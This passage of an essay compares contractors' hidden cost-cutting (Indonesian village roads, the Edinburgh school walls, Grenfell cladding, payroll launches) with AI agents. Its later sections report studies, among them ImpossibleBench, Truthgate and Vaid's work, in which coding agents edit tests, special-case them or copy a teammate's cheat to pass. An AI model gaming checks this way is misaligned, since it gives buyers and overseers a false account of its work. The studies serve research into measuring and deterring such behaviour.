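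- measured: λ × (weight in the evaluation) + (1 − λ) × (value to the buyer)
- unmeasured: (1 − λ) × (value to the buyer)

The second term represents the buyer's priorities that the model has absorbed. An unmeasured quality counts only through this term, so the agent favors the measured ones. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than the buyer would choose, and they present this as an instance of Holmstrom and Milgrom's result about measured and unmeasured tasks.

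Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between passing the tests and keeping the code readable, and its score on each equals the square root of the effort it puts in. The clinic values both scores equally. The evaluation gives the tests the same weight as the clinic does but ignores readability.

| λ | Effort on the tests | Effort on readability | Total value to the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
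| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

An agent does the clinic little harm here even when the score drives half of its behaviour, but the harm becomes serious when the score drives nearly all of it.

Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents receive more tools. Each pair of tools may interact in a way that creates a new kind of error, such as the calendar passing the email program a date in the wrong format. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. It follows from their assumptions that the share of qualities covered by evaluation falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

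They also conclude that the distortion must grow as coverage falls, but this does not follow. If the evaluation covers nothing, every weight in their model shrinks by the same factor, and the agent divides its effort as the buyer would. In the example with λ at 0.5, the clinic loses about 5% of the best possible value. Adding 98 more unmeasured qualities of equal value reduces the loss to about 0.5%, because the agent neglects them all equally and the one measured quality no longer takes much effort away from the rest.

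Their reply to the obvious objection, that the whole job could be given a single overall score, is also weak. They say one number covers only one dimension of quality, but the buyer's total valuation in their own model is one number, and an agent rewarded with it would divide its effort correctly. In practice, though, nobody knows how to compute that number for the clinic's booking system.

Wang and Huang's theory implies that the same AI model should do worse on unchecked qualities when it has more tools. This prediction is testable, but they ran no experiments.

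### Choosing a model and a token budget

Sreenivas and Larson model a supplier closer to the company or the reseller. A buyer delegates a task and sees only how accurate the results are. The supplier privately picks a language model and a number of tokens, x. Accuracy rises with tokens but levels off:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k is how quickly it gets there. The supplier receives a share α of the value of the result and pays c per token, so it maximises αq(x) − cx. Its best budget is

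x = (1/k) × ln(αMk/c),

or zero if the share is too small to cover the cost of even the first tokens. Adding a flat payment to the contract changes neither the budget nor the choice of model. A flat payment with no share and no acceptance test would therefore buy no reasoning at all.

The choice of model can matter more than the number of tokens. Sreenivas and Larson prove that when the better model needs a larger share than the weaker one to be worth running, the supplier switches to it suddenly, and at most at one share. They fitted their curves to small, freely available models, after adding an initial stretch of tokens that produce no right answers. For one pair, the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on competition mathematics problems, the switch should come at a share of about 37% if the larger model costs four times as much per token.

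On those fitted curves, a supplier with a 30% share would run the small model for about 660 tokens and get 47% of the problems right. With a 40% share, it would run the larger model for about 610 tokens and get 71% right. The buyer does best by offering the smallest share that makes the supplier switch to the larger model.

Their contract has no acceptance test, but the same curves show how one would affect a supplier working for a fixed price. Suppose the buyer pays a flat fee only if the work reaches 45% accuracy. Reaching that level costs 2.8 units with the small model and 6.9 with the larger one, so a supplier minimizing its cost uses the small model and delivers no more than the required 45%. If the test required 60%, the small model could never pass, and the supplier would have to use the larger one at a cost of 9.1.

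To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson had a learning algorithm try combinations of model and budget over 2,000 rounds. For the Llama pair, it learned to switch at 41%, and for most pairs the learned and predicted values were within about 15% of each other. This confirms that a profit-seeking program can learn the predicted behaviour, but it isn't evidence about what companies do, because Sreenivas and Larson set the token costs themselves and mostly chose them so that a switch would exist.

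Three larger language models also made the same choices, with instructions to maximise profit. All three moved towards the better model as the share rose, but spent fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. Someone who saw only the low token use might mistake it for shading, although it reduced the supplier's profit.

### Whether models pay for effort that helps others

An agent might do the extra work even when it could shade. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a text game. Two agents each have a set of options with visible values, and one option in each set is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must give up a chance to earn points on its own question and pay a fee. It can then post an anonymous warning.

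In the most tightly controlled version, a script played the partner, so paying for the information always led to team success. The model under test gave up 0.35 points plus the fee and received its share of a team prize worth 1 point. With a fee of 0.10, it needed a share of at least 0.45 to break even. At a share of 0.40 it would lose 0.05 by paying, although the team as a whole would gain 0.55. Malenfant varied the fee and the share over 3,015 decisions for each of five models. Three of them switched close to the break-even point:

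| Model | Paid when it would lose 0.05 | Paid at break-even | Paid when it would gain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 0% | 3% | nearly 100% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 paid more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 paid in 98% of the decisions where it stood to lose, and separate questions showed that it understood the payoffs perfectly. Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46% of such decisions, far more often than in those just below break-even, so self-interest explains only part of its behaviour. In their visible reasoning, these two models sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

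Fable 5's generosity in one setting did not carry over to another. In the full game without a scripted partner, it paid in 56% of episodes when the fee was zero but only 6% when the fee was 0.15.

Some models therefore withhold useful effort when it would lower their own payoff, and others supply it anyway. But the losses were points described in a prompt, and no model saved any computing by refusing. A model that responds to a stated payoff is also partly following instructions. The experiment is better evidence that models can respond to incentives like a contractor's than that they look for ways to save effort unprompted.

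Another part of the study more closely resembles quality shading. Malenfant used a method called GEPA, in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions based on its scores. Muse Spark's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. Its new instructions were to assume that the most valuable option was unsafe and take the next best, which happened to be right throughout the game. When Malenfant broke that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, success fell to zero. With the original instructions, success was 89% and 100% under the same two changes. A different optimisation method, which scored instructions on cases that looked identical but had different hidden answers, produced instructions under which the model kept paying for the information.

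### A test for an analogue

Three conditions together make an agent's behaviour an analogue of quality shading:

- some quality that the buyer cares about lies outside the check;
- cutting that quality saves the agent effort or raises its reward;
- the behaviour changes when the check changes.

The first two conditions hold for the agent that leaves out protection against double booking, because none of the clinic's twelve checks covers it and building it takes tokens. To examine the third, the clinic could add a test in which two clients request the same slot at the same moment. If the agent now builds the protection, it was able to do so all along. If the protection is still missing or broken, the agent probably cannot build it.

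*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) models two separate reasons an agent's output can fall short. The agent may be unable to produce some combinations of qualities, or the reward may describe the desired output too coarsely. In the model, a larger computing budget lets the agent produce more of everything but does not widen the range of mixtures that rewards can obtain from it. If the model is right, giving the clinic's agent more tokens would not by itself restore a quality that the reward leaves out.

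The agent may have left out the protection because nobody had told it that two clients might book at once, and adding a test also gives it that information. A fairer experiment would first put the requirement in the statement of work without testing for it. If the agent then builds the protection, the original fault was a gap in the instructions. If it builds the protection only when a test covers it, that looks like shading.

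Habit makes the third condition harder to apply. A model that learned in training to stop when the visible tests pass might do so even after the buyer announces a hidden inspection, and its omission would then look like inability. Asking it to build the missing part as a separate task would help distinguish habit from inability, since a model that succeeds had the ability and did not use it. The developer might have to change the checks used in training to correct such a habit, and neither the clinic nor a reseller can do that.

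## Cheaper materials and hidden workmanship

The storeroom's owner could see the paint peel because it was on the outside, but most of a building is behind or underneath something else. A crew lays stone under a floor, ties two layers of wall together across a gap or fits insulation behind panels, and covers the work within days. Faults may take years to show, often after the warranty has run out. Inspectors visit occasionally and check a small part of the job. A contractor who saves money on the hidden parts can therefore expect to bear very little of the buyer's loss.

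### One floor, from specification to sign-off

The storeroom has a concrete floor of 80 square metres. The specification calls for "150 mm of compacted hardcore" beneath it, which can mean anything from clean quarried stone to crushed rubble. The contractor based his bid on 12 cubic metres of quarried stone at $55 per cubic metre. Then a demolition firm offers him rubble at $20, which saves him $420. The rubble contains old plaster, which can swell and damage concrete in damp ground.

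A lorry delivers rubble on Monday with a ticket that reads "12 m³ hardcore". The crew spreads and rolls the rubble on Tuesday, then covers it with plastic sheeting and pours the concrete on Wednesday. The architect, who visits every second Friday, finds a hard, level floor, files the ticket and certifies the work for payment. Nobody has lied, but the floor starts to crack in its fifth year.

If the architect had been suspicious, drilling a few cores through the concrete might have cost $600, more than the contractor saved. Under a clause like the one in the FAR, the contractor pays for opening up the floor only if this reveals a defect. Rubble counts as hardcore, so there was no defect, and the owner would have had to pay for the drilling without gaining a claim against the contractor.

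If the contractor had laid 100 mm of good stone instead, he would have broken the contract, and a core could have proved it if the architect drilled in the right place. If he had skimped on a fifth of the floor, one core drilled at random would have had a 20% chance of hitting the thin part, and ten would have had an 89% chance of hitting it at least once.

### Digging up village roads

For *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), engineers dug ten cores in each of several hundred new village roads in Java. An Indonesian government programme, financed by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800 to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers itself, without contractors, and had to account for every rupiah.

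The grant was a lump sum, and a village could spend any surplus on other projects. Unlike a fixed-price contractor, the team members could not keep what they saved. To make money they had to falsify the accounts, for instance by agreeing with a supplier to put extra gravel on the receipt. Olken was therefore measuring theft rather than quality shading. The team members were most like a contractor on a unit-price contract who bills for stone he never laid, since a fixed-price contractor doesn't need to invent quantities.

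To estimate what a road had actually cost, the engineers measured the thickness of the layers in the cores and multiplied it by the road's length and width. Surveyors collected three to five prices for each material from sources outside the village and took the median. They also asked workers what the project had paid them. Some material is lost even on an honest project, so Olken built four 60-metre test roads, measured the materials in the trucks, and then had engineers dig up samples to see how much they would find.

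Before work began, villages in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their road. Elsewhere the chance of an audit was about 4%. The table gives the percentage of reported spending that the engineers could not account for. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if audits had no effect.

| Spending on | Ordinary villages | Villages promised an audit | Effect of audits (points) | p-value |
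|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | 27.7 | 19.2 | −8.5 | 0.058 |
| Road plus culverts, walls and similar | 29.1 | 19.9 | −9.1 | 0.034 |
| Materials in the road | 24.0 | 16.2 | −7.8 | 0.143 |
| Unskilled labour in the road | 31.2 | 23.1 | −7.7 | 0.477 |

Olken's final estimate is a reduction of about eight points, or roughly 30% of the missing money. The row on materials is the most relevant here, but on its own that result could be due to chance. The levels are also less certain than the differences, because they depend on how well four short test roads represent several hundred real ones.

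Almost all of the missing money came from overstated quantities of materials. The prices that villages reported matched the market, presumably because anyone can look up the price of gravel, but nobody can see how much of it is in a road. The government's own auditors also had trouble judging quantities. They scored each project on its physical condition and its paperwork. Villages with better paperwork had less money missing, but the score for physical condition had no clear relation to the missing money.

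Olken also had a way to distinguish dishonesty from lack of skill. An unskilled builder should do badly on both cheap features, such as the shape of the rocks or the slope of the road, and expensive ones, such as the volume of stone, while a thief has more reason to economise on the expensive ones. The audits did not change the cheap features, so they had probably not just led villages to choose more skilled builders.

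The threat of an audit seems to have been enough to reduce missing spending, since the engineers took their core samples before the agency's main round of audits. Nearly 20% of spending was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly breaches of procedure such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives in audited villages, and the auditors did not check who worked on the road. Olken suggests that one form of corruption may have replaced another, although officials might also have hired relatives because they wanted a better road and trusted them to build it.

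Ordinary villagers were less help with materials. Handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending raised attendance by about 40% and reduced the money missing from wages, but had no effect on missing materials. A villager who has not received his wages knows it and has a reason to complain, while a thin layer of stone harms each villager only slightly.

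### The school walls in Edinburgh

A cavity wall has two layers, held together across a gap by metal ties. The bricklayer sets the ties in the mortar as the wall goes up, and nobody can see them afterwards. A wall of this kind collapsed at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. The inquiry, led by Professor John Cole, examined 17 schools built under a public-private finance scheme and reported in 2017. The Herald reports that he found them badly built and poorly inspected, and that the collapse was one of five avoidable incidents at Scottish schools.

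A private consortium and the council were responsible for building and checking the schools in the £360 million Edinburgh project, and Miller Construction was the main contractor. According to BBC News' *Edinburgh school wall collapse report highlights 'lack of scrutiny'*, Cole held the design-and-build contractor ultimately responsible for laying the bricks and ties, supervising that work and checking its quality. He did not think one rogue bricklayer was to blame. Either nobody had inspected the poor work or somebody had seen it and ignored it. He thought a clerk of works, who inspects the site for the client, might have made a difference.

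Cole questioned whether the drive for faster and cheaper building harmed quality. A fixed price can add to that pressure, but the pressure exists without one. Placing a tie badly mostly saves a few moments of a bricklayer's time. A bricklayer paid by the brick gains by hurrying, whatever kind of contract the council signed. One paid by the hour gains almost nothing, so if he places a tie badly, he may not know how deep it should go.

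### The cladding on Grenfell Tower

The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, added an outer layer of insulation and panels. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread over the outside of the tower and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) attributes the rapid spread primarily to the choice of cladding. The panels were aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a flammable plastic. The original specification was for zinc.

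The finances behind the switch are unusually well documented. Inside Housing reports that Rydon, which became the main contractor in 2014, had made the lowest of three bids at £9.2 million, while the next lowest was £9.9 million. The client, which managed the borough's council housing, needed to cut £800,000 from the winning bid to meet its budget, according to the Fire Protection Association. Construction Management reports that the client began talks with Rydon before the procurement process was complete, although its lawyers had advised that this would be improper. Rydon agreed to lower its price if it won.

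Cheaper cladding was one of the cuts. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, estimated that the type of panel eventually used would save £419,627, but Rydon told the client it would save £293,368, Inside Housing reported from the hearings. The difference is about £126,000, or 30% of the saving. One of Rydon's managers admitted to the inquiry that the company had kept the difference, according to the Fire Protection Association.

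This case differs from the rubble under the storeroom because the client knew about the switch and received most of the saving, though it did not know how large the saving was. The Building Regulations also gave protection beyond the contract. They required the outside walls of any building to "adequately resist the spread of fire", so walls that failed to do so were unlawful whatever the client had agreed to. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry also describes a failure to understand the materials, which suggests that ignorance played a part as well as the wish to save money.

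A different pricing arrangement might not have helped much. Under a cost-plus contract, the client would have received the whole £419,627 saving but would still have had to find £800,000. The fixed total did, however, let Rydon hide part of the saving, because the client had no right to see what the cladding cost.

The local authority's building control department was supposed to catch errors in the design before work started, but didn't. The certificate it issues at the end of a project is legally evidence, but not conclusive evidence, that the work meets the regulations. The client could have hired its own design adviser at modest expense, and the panel called the client's decision not to do so foolish.

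A much smaller contract on the same project fits the theory better. Exova, a fire engineering firm, quoted a fixed fee of £2,865 for a report on the fire safety of the existing tower, including a site visit. The engineer who wrote the draft found the layout hard to follow from the drawings but never visited the tower. She filled the gaps with assumptions, including that the tower had a lift designed for firefighters, although the architect had told her it had none. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry describes a colleague's review of the draft as "little better than a rubber stamp". Exova never finished the report, and neither the architect nor the client seems to have asked why.

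Exova would have had to pay for a site visit out of its £2,865 fee, so leaving it out saved money. But the engineer did not have a copy of the proposal that promised the visit. She was working to a short deadline, and two of her colleagues each thought the other was in charge of finishing the job. These details point more towards confusion than deliberate cost-cutting, though someone who knew only about the fee and the missing visit would suspect cost-cutting.

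Barbara Lane, a fire engineer who gave expert evidence, saw a culture of "getting things through" in Exova's emails, with people focused more on winning building control's approval than on keeping residents safe. The panel agreed and had noticed the same attitude in many others who worked on the tower.

### What disasters leave out

Inquiries follow collapses and fires, so they provide little evidence of how often contractors use cheap materials or how often those materials cause harm. If nine in ten large building contracts have a fixed price, about nine in ten disasters will involve fixed-price contracts even if the type of contract makes no difference. To find out whether it matters, researchers would have to compare similar buildings built under different contracts, including buildings that have not failed.

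Hindsight also distorts these cases. Investigators who know that the panels burned can read a cost-cutting email as an ignored warning, while thousands of similar emails about harmless savings never reach an inquiry. Smith and Tolson, in *Grenfell*, note that the inquiry could not identify any single cause of the tragedy in its final report. Edinburgh and Grenfell are good evidence that serious faults can get past several layers of checking, but they do little to show that the form of pricing caused those faults.

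### Code that passes its tests and is still unsafe

Acceptance tests play the role for a coding agent that building control played at Grenfell. They determine whether the work is accepted, and they may not cover what the buyer most needs. (Editing the tests is a different act, closer to forging the certificate.) Code stays visible, unlike work buried under concrete, but the clinic's manager could not judge it by reading it, and a missing security check causes no trouble until somebody attacks the system.

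*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models on 353 programs with planted security flaws. A typical program had about 1,000 lines of code in 28 files. The agents had to locate the flaws themselves and repair them without breaking anything. They could run tests of the program's ordinary functions, but not the attacks that would decide whether a repair had worked.

Every program already passed its ordinary tests when the agent received it, so an agent that stopped as soon as the visible tests passed would have returned it unchanged. The untouched programs scored an average of 44.5 out of 100 on the hidden grading. After the agents had worked on them, the average was between 50.9 and 76.4, depending on the model and on the software that connected it to its tools. Luo and colleagues do not discuss the implication for shading, which is that the instruction to repair the flaws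 was enough to get some security work out of every model, without any visible test to reward it.

The most successful combination, which used the model GLM-5.3, achieved a full score on only 28% of the programs. In a review of 253 failed attempts, the most common fault, at 38%, was that the agent fixed a flaw in some places but not in others. A wrong diagnosis accounted for another 23%.

Luo and colleagues then checked whether repairs that had passed every test, including the hidden attacks, were complete. Security experts judged 8 out of 100 incomplete. The 100 seem to be all the successful repairs from the GLM-5.3 combination, since 28.33% of 353 is 100. If so, the rate describes only one model, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The tests were also unusually thorough, because Luo and colleagues included a program only if its hidden tests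 caught every deliberately weakened version of the correct repair. The clinic's twelve checks include no attacks and would let far more incomplete repairs through.

The eight incomplete repairs meet the first condition for an analogue of quality shading, since the buyer cares about flaws that the tests miss. The second condition is probably met, because searching the rest of the program for the same flaw uses tokens, but Luo and colleagues do not report whether the agents that stopped early used fewer. The third condition, that the agents would have done better under a different check, is untested because the study did not vary the checks.

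Inability explains much of the result about as well as shading does. When Luo and colleagues built easy, medium and hard versions of the same programs, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 44% on the easy ones to 13% on the hard ones. An agent that rations its effort would also do worse on harder programs, so the drop does not rule out shading. However, a contractor who shades quality usually passes the inspection, while most of these agents failed tests they had every reason to pass, despite explicit instructions to make the programs secure.

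The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would give one group of agents the programs with the attacks visible and another group the same programs with the attacks hidden, then separately request a repair of each flaw left open. Luo and colleagues budgeted about $5,000 to run all nine models on all 353 programs with two sets of tools, or roughly 80 cents an attempt. Building the same school twice would cost far more, so researchers could settle the question far more easily for agents than for bricklayers.

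Someone has to read the code to judge whether another programmer could understand it, and hidden attacks would not help. Experts also found the eight incomplete repairs by reading code that had already passed.

### A cheaper model under the same name

A reseller or computing provider can advertise one model and send some of its customers' requests to a smaller one, which is a closer counterpart to the rubble under the storeroom. The answers arrive in the same format and under the same name, much as the delivery ticket read "hardcore".

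Whether this is shading depends on what the provider promised. If the contract names the model, a secret swap is a breach and quite possibly fraud. If the contract specifies only "our AI assistant", the provider may use any model, and a swap that makes the answers worse is quality shading in the strict sense.

According to Sreenivas and Larson's fitted curves for the two Llama models, sending a mathematics problem to the smaller model lowers the chance of a right answer by 24 percentage points and saves the provider about 73% of its computing cost, given the fourfold difference in token cost.

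A buyer could check for swaps as Olken checked for missing stone, by comparing samples with a reference known to be genuine. She would send the provider a set of problems, run the same problems on her own copy of the advertised model, and compare the scores. If the provider had swapped every request, 100 problems would be plenty, because the expected gap of 24 points is more than five times the standard error. If it had swapped one request in ten, it would save about 7% of its computing bill, and the expected score would fall by only 2.4 points. The buyer would then need about 1,400 problems for the gap to reach twice the standard error. Occasional swaps are hard to detect for the same reason that one core sample would probably miss a thin patch of gravel.

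A gap would not prove that the provider had cheated, because different hardware, different settings or a software update can also change a model's answers. The buyer would need an equivalent of Olken's test roads, such as running her own copy of the model under several ordinary conditions to see how much the score varies. She would also have to make her test problems look like everyday requests, because a provider that recognised them could send them to the good model and everything else to the cheaper one.

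The test for an analogue is easier to apply here than to the security repairs. Most buyers don't check which model they are getting, and the provider saves money by using a smaller one. To test the third condition, a buyer could announce regular audits to some providers chosen at random, audit the rest without warning, and see whether the announcement reduced swaps. If it did, the company would be shading quality rather than the smaller model, which may be answering as well as it can.

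All this works only if the buyer can get a copy of the advertised model. The Llama models are free to download. If the model is closed, she can compare this month's answers only with last month's or with answers from another company that sells access to the same model.

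## Minimal testing and tests made easy to pass

The clinic's twelve checks missed the double booking because none of them covered it. A supplier can also influence the tests, since it runs many of them and often helps decide what counts as a pass.

The firm building the booking system might skip its usual pre-launch trial with ten years of invented records, or run only the clinic's twelve acceptance checks. If the ninth check fails, the firm might rewrite it or persuade the manager that the fault is minor enough to repair after launch. Skipping the trial is quality shading, and so is running only the twelve checks if the firm suspects that they miss serious faults. Rewriting the check in secret is a breach of contract and possibly fraud, while easing it with the manager's consent changes what the contract requires.

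A firm on a fixed price saves money by testing less because it avoids paying for both the test and the repair of any fault the test would have found. Suppose a test costs $1,200 and has a 40% chance of exposing a fault that costs $3,000 to fix. Running the test costs the firm $2,400 on average. If fixing the same fault under warranty after launch would cost $9,000, skipping the test costs an average of $3,600 multiplied by the chance that the fault shows up before the warranty ends. The firm gains from running the test only if that chance is above two thirds. A firm paid by the hour would earn money from both the test and the repair.

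### When the contractor tests its own road

Builders test their own work too, and the federal inspection clause requires it. On a road job, the contractor's technicians might measure the asphalt's density every day while the highway agency tests fewer samples itself. The agency can then compare the two sets of results, much as Olken compared the villages' accounts with the samples his engineers dug up.

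Suppose the asphalt averages 93% of its maximum possible density, with a standard deviation of one point, and the contract requires at least 92%. About 16% of tests would fail. If the contractor discards every failing result and samples again until one passes, its records will average 93.3% with a standard deviation of 0.8, while the agency's tests will still average 93.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0. It would take about 80 tests from each side for the gap between the means to reach twice its standard error, so one short job would rarely reveal the retesting.

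A narrower spread also has innocent explanations. The contractor may have one technician using one machine all season, while the agency's samples pass through several laboratories. The two may sample at different places, such as the lorry and the finished road. A technician who repeats a strange result may be correcting a real mistake. Both sides can test halves of the same samples to help tell these explanations apart. If the halves agree, the laboratories measure alike. If the contractor's other results then look better than the agency's, the contractor is probably choosing where to sample or which results to record.

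### Two payroll systems that passed

Software teams usually grade defects by severity and set exit criteria, which are the conditions for ending a phase of testing. An exit criterion might allow no severity 1 defects and at most five at severity 2. A team that does not meet the criterion can repair the defects, regrade them as less severe, or relax the criterion.

Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in the Australian state, replaced the payroll system for its 78,000 staff, with IBM as prime contractor. Acceptance testing ended in January 2010 and the system launched in March, according to Ross (2013), who headed a testing firm with a role in the project. The official inquiry concluded that the launch was about two and a half years later than the contract required (Bright Law, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry Report*). Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT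 disaster* reports that some workers then went without pay and others were overpaid.

Queensland's Auditor-General, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, judged that changes to the plan for handling defects of severity 2, 3 and 4 did much to get the project through the exit criteria for acceptance testing. The Project Board believed that some severity 2 defects had acceptable workarounds and would not cause wrong pay. Staff were to repair the remaining defects after launch, starting before the first pay run. The project also went live without a full system and integration test, which checks whether all the parts work together.

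Accepting a workaround can be sensible for a single defect, but the extra work adds up across defects. If one defect affects 5% of 78,000 staff and each correction takes a clerk two minutes, it adds 130 hours of work to every pay run. Ten such defects add 1,300 hours, and a board that reviews them one at a time may never see that total. An integration test might have exposed the problem.

Official reviews blamed both IBM and the Queensland government. According to Delimiter, the Auditor-General's 2010 audit attributed the difficulties to poorly defined scope and poor governance, especially by the government. That partly supports IBM's case, because a supplier cannot test thoroughly against requirements that the buyer has not settled. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013), led by Richard Chesterman, concluded that the state should never have appointed IBM. iTnews'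 *IBM should never have been appointed, finds Qld payroll inquiry* reports that the commission also strongly criticised decisions by senior public servants and contractors. Ross quotes the commission's estimate that the system would cost about A$1.2 billion over the next eight years.

New Zealand's Novopay system was supposed to pay about 110,000 teachers and other school staff. *A Critical Evaluation of Failure in a Nearshore Outsourcing Project* (Clear, Raza and MacDonell, 2013) traces its history from public documents, and was written while a ministerial inquiry was still under way. The Australian company Talent2 beat ten other bidders in 2005 and was to run the payroll from 2010. The Ministry of Education delayed the launch, partly to allow enough time for testing, and the government renegotiated the contract twice. The early plan was to start with the South Island and add the North Island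 later in the year, which would have tested the system live on part of the country, but every school moved to Novopay on 20 August 2012.

Ten workstream leaders and three cabinet ministers approved the launch when the project had 147 known defects. It is hard to judge whether that was reckless without knowing how severe the defects were. The first pay run went wrong, and the head of a principals' council described the trouble as "around the fringes", in leave calculations and the pay of relief teachers. Clear and colleagues also list a "KPI holiday", which relaxed the standards for the running service during the changeover.

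The ministry did pay for outside testing. Its contracts with Assurity Consulting grew from NZ$350,000 to NZ$842,000, about 3% of the NZ$29.4 million spent on development and implementation. More testing does not help much if the people in charge launch despite the problems it finds.

They may have had reasons to launch. When Datacom took over the same payroll in 1996, the old system was "disintegrating by the day", its chairman later wrote, so the new one had to run even though it was unsteady. Teachers went unpaid then too. If the old system is about to fail, launching a faulty replacement can do less harm than waiting, and agreeing on a list of defects to fix later is an honest way to do it.

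In both projects, the people responsible for the launch knew about the defects, so neither was simply a case of a supplier exploiting an ignorant buyer. The staff who were paid incorrectly had no say in the decision to launch. A supplier that wants its final payment and an official who wants to end an embarrassing delay both gain from loosening the exit criteria, and neither is paid through the new system.

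### Tests that no honest agent can pass

Agents sometimes face tests that correct work cannot pass, and *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation on purpose. It uses tasks from two existing sets: SWE-bench, which contains real repairs to open-source software, and LiveCodeBench, which contains short, self-contained programming problems. It alters the tests to contradict each task's written description, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a second test that contradicts the first. If the description of the clinic's system said that appointments last 30 minutes, an altered test might require 40.

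Zhong and colleagues told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by departing from the description, so the researchers did not have to judge its intentions. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that behaved differently when a test was running.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, later ran three newer Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench version.

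| Model | Tasks | Passed by cheating | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one changed answer | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one changed answer | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
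| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one changed answer | 43% | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one changed answer | 5.6% | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one changed answer | 3.3% | Ghosh |

None of the models Ghosh tested passed a task with contradictory tests. The two sets of LiveCodeBench figures do not form a trend, because Zhong and colleagues gave models no tools and up to ten attempts, while Ghosh gave them tools and three attempts. The middle-sized Sonnet also cheated far more than the larger Opus or the smaller Haiku, so ability alone does not explain the differences.

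The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the high rates partly measure how models resolve conflicting instructions. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording helped much less, lowering GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

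Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a way to stop and flag the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on SWE-bench then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The two OpenAI models seem to have cheated largely because the setup otherwise made them retry after every failure. Similarly, a contractor would find it easier to be honest about an inspector's faulty gauge if reporting it meant not having to keep trying to pass the inspection.

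Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but this is weaker evidence about motive than it looks, because an agent that cannot see a wrong answer cannot copy it even if it is willing to. Hiding the tests also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks.

### Telling the agent what counts as accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of acceptance criteria. Vaid gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. When he also told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when he did not. The agents who were told this worked alone and the others worked in teams, but that probably does not explain the gap, because only 7% cheated in a separate experiment where agents worked alone and were not told this.

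The sentence offered no money and did not make honest work any harder. The agents learned from it how somebody would judge the code, and many then worked to that standard instead of the written rule. Builders might respond similarly if an architect announced that she would certify any floor that passed a spirit-level check. Some agents may have misread the sentence as permission, though, rather than looking for a loophole in their instructions.

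Vaid found that cheating spread between agents. In ten comparisons across several models, agents who could see a teammate's accepted cheat were far more likely to cheat than those working alone or with an empty record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the shared record still cheated. That resembles the attitude of "getting things through" at Grenfell, except that some agents copied work they could see had been rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The spread also depended on the problem. In Vaid's largest networks, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

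Of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, 16 were in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests, so frustration does not explain every case. Most of the others followed failed tests, but more failures in a row did not make cheating more likely. Cheating was also easy to deter. Telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests reduced its cheats from 22 to 1 on the same 60 tasks, and a notice saying only that the session was being recorded reduced them to 6. The number of honest passes on the original tasks did not fall.

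### When honest work was possible

ImpossibleBench gives agents impossible tasks to show what they do when honest work is bound to fail. The painter who skips a coat to save money could have applied it. Queensland's project is a better human parallel because it had trouble meeting its exit criteria and then changed how it treated the defects.

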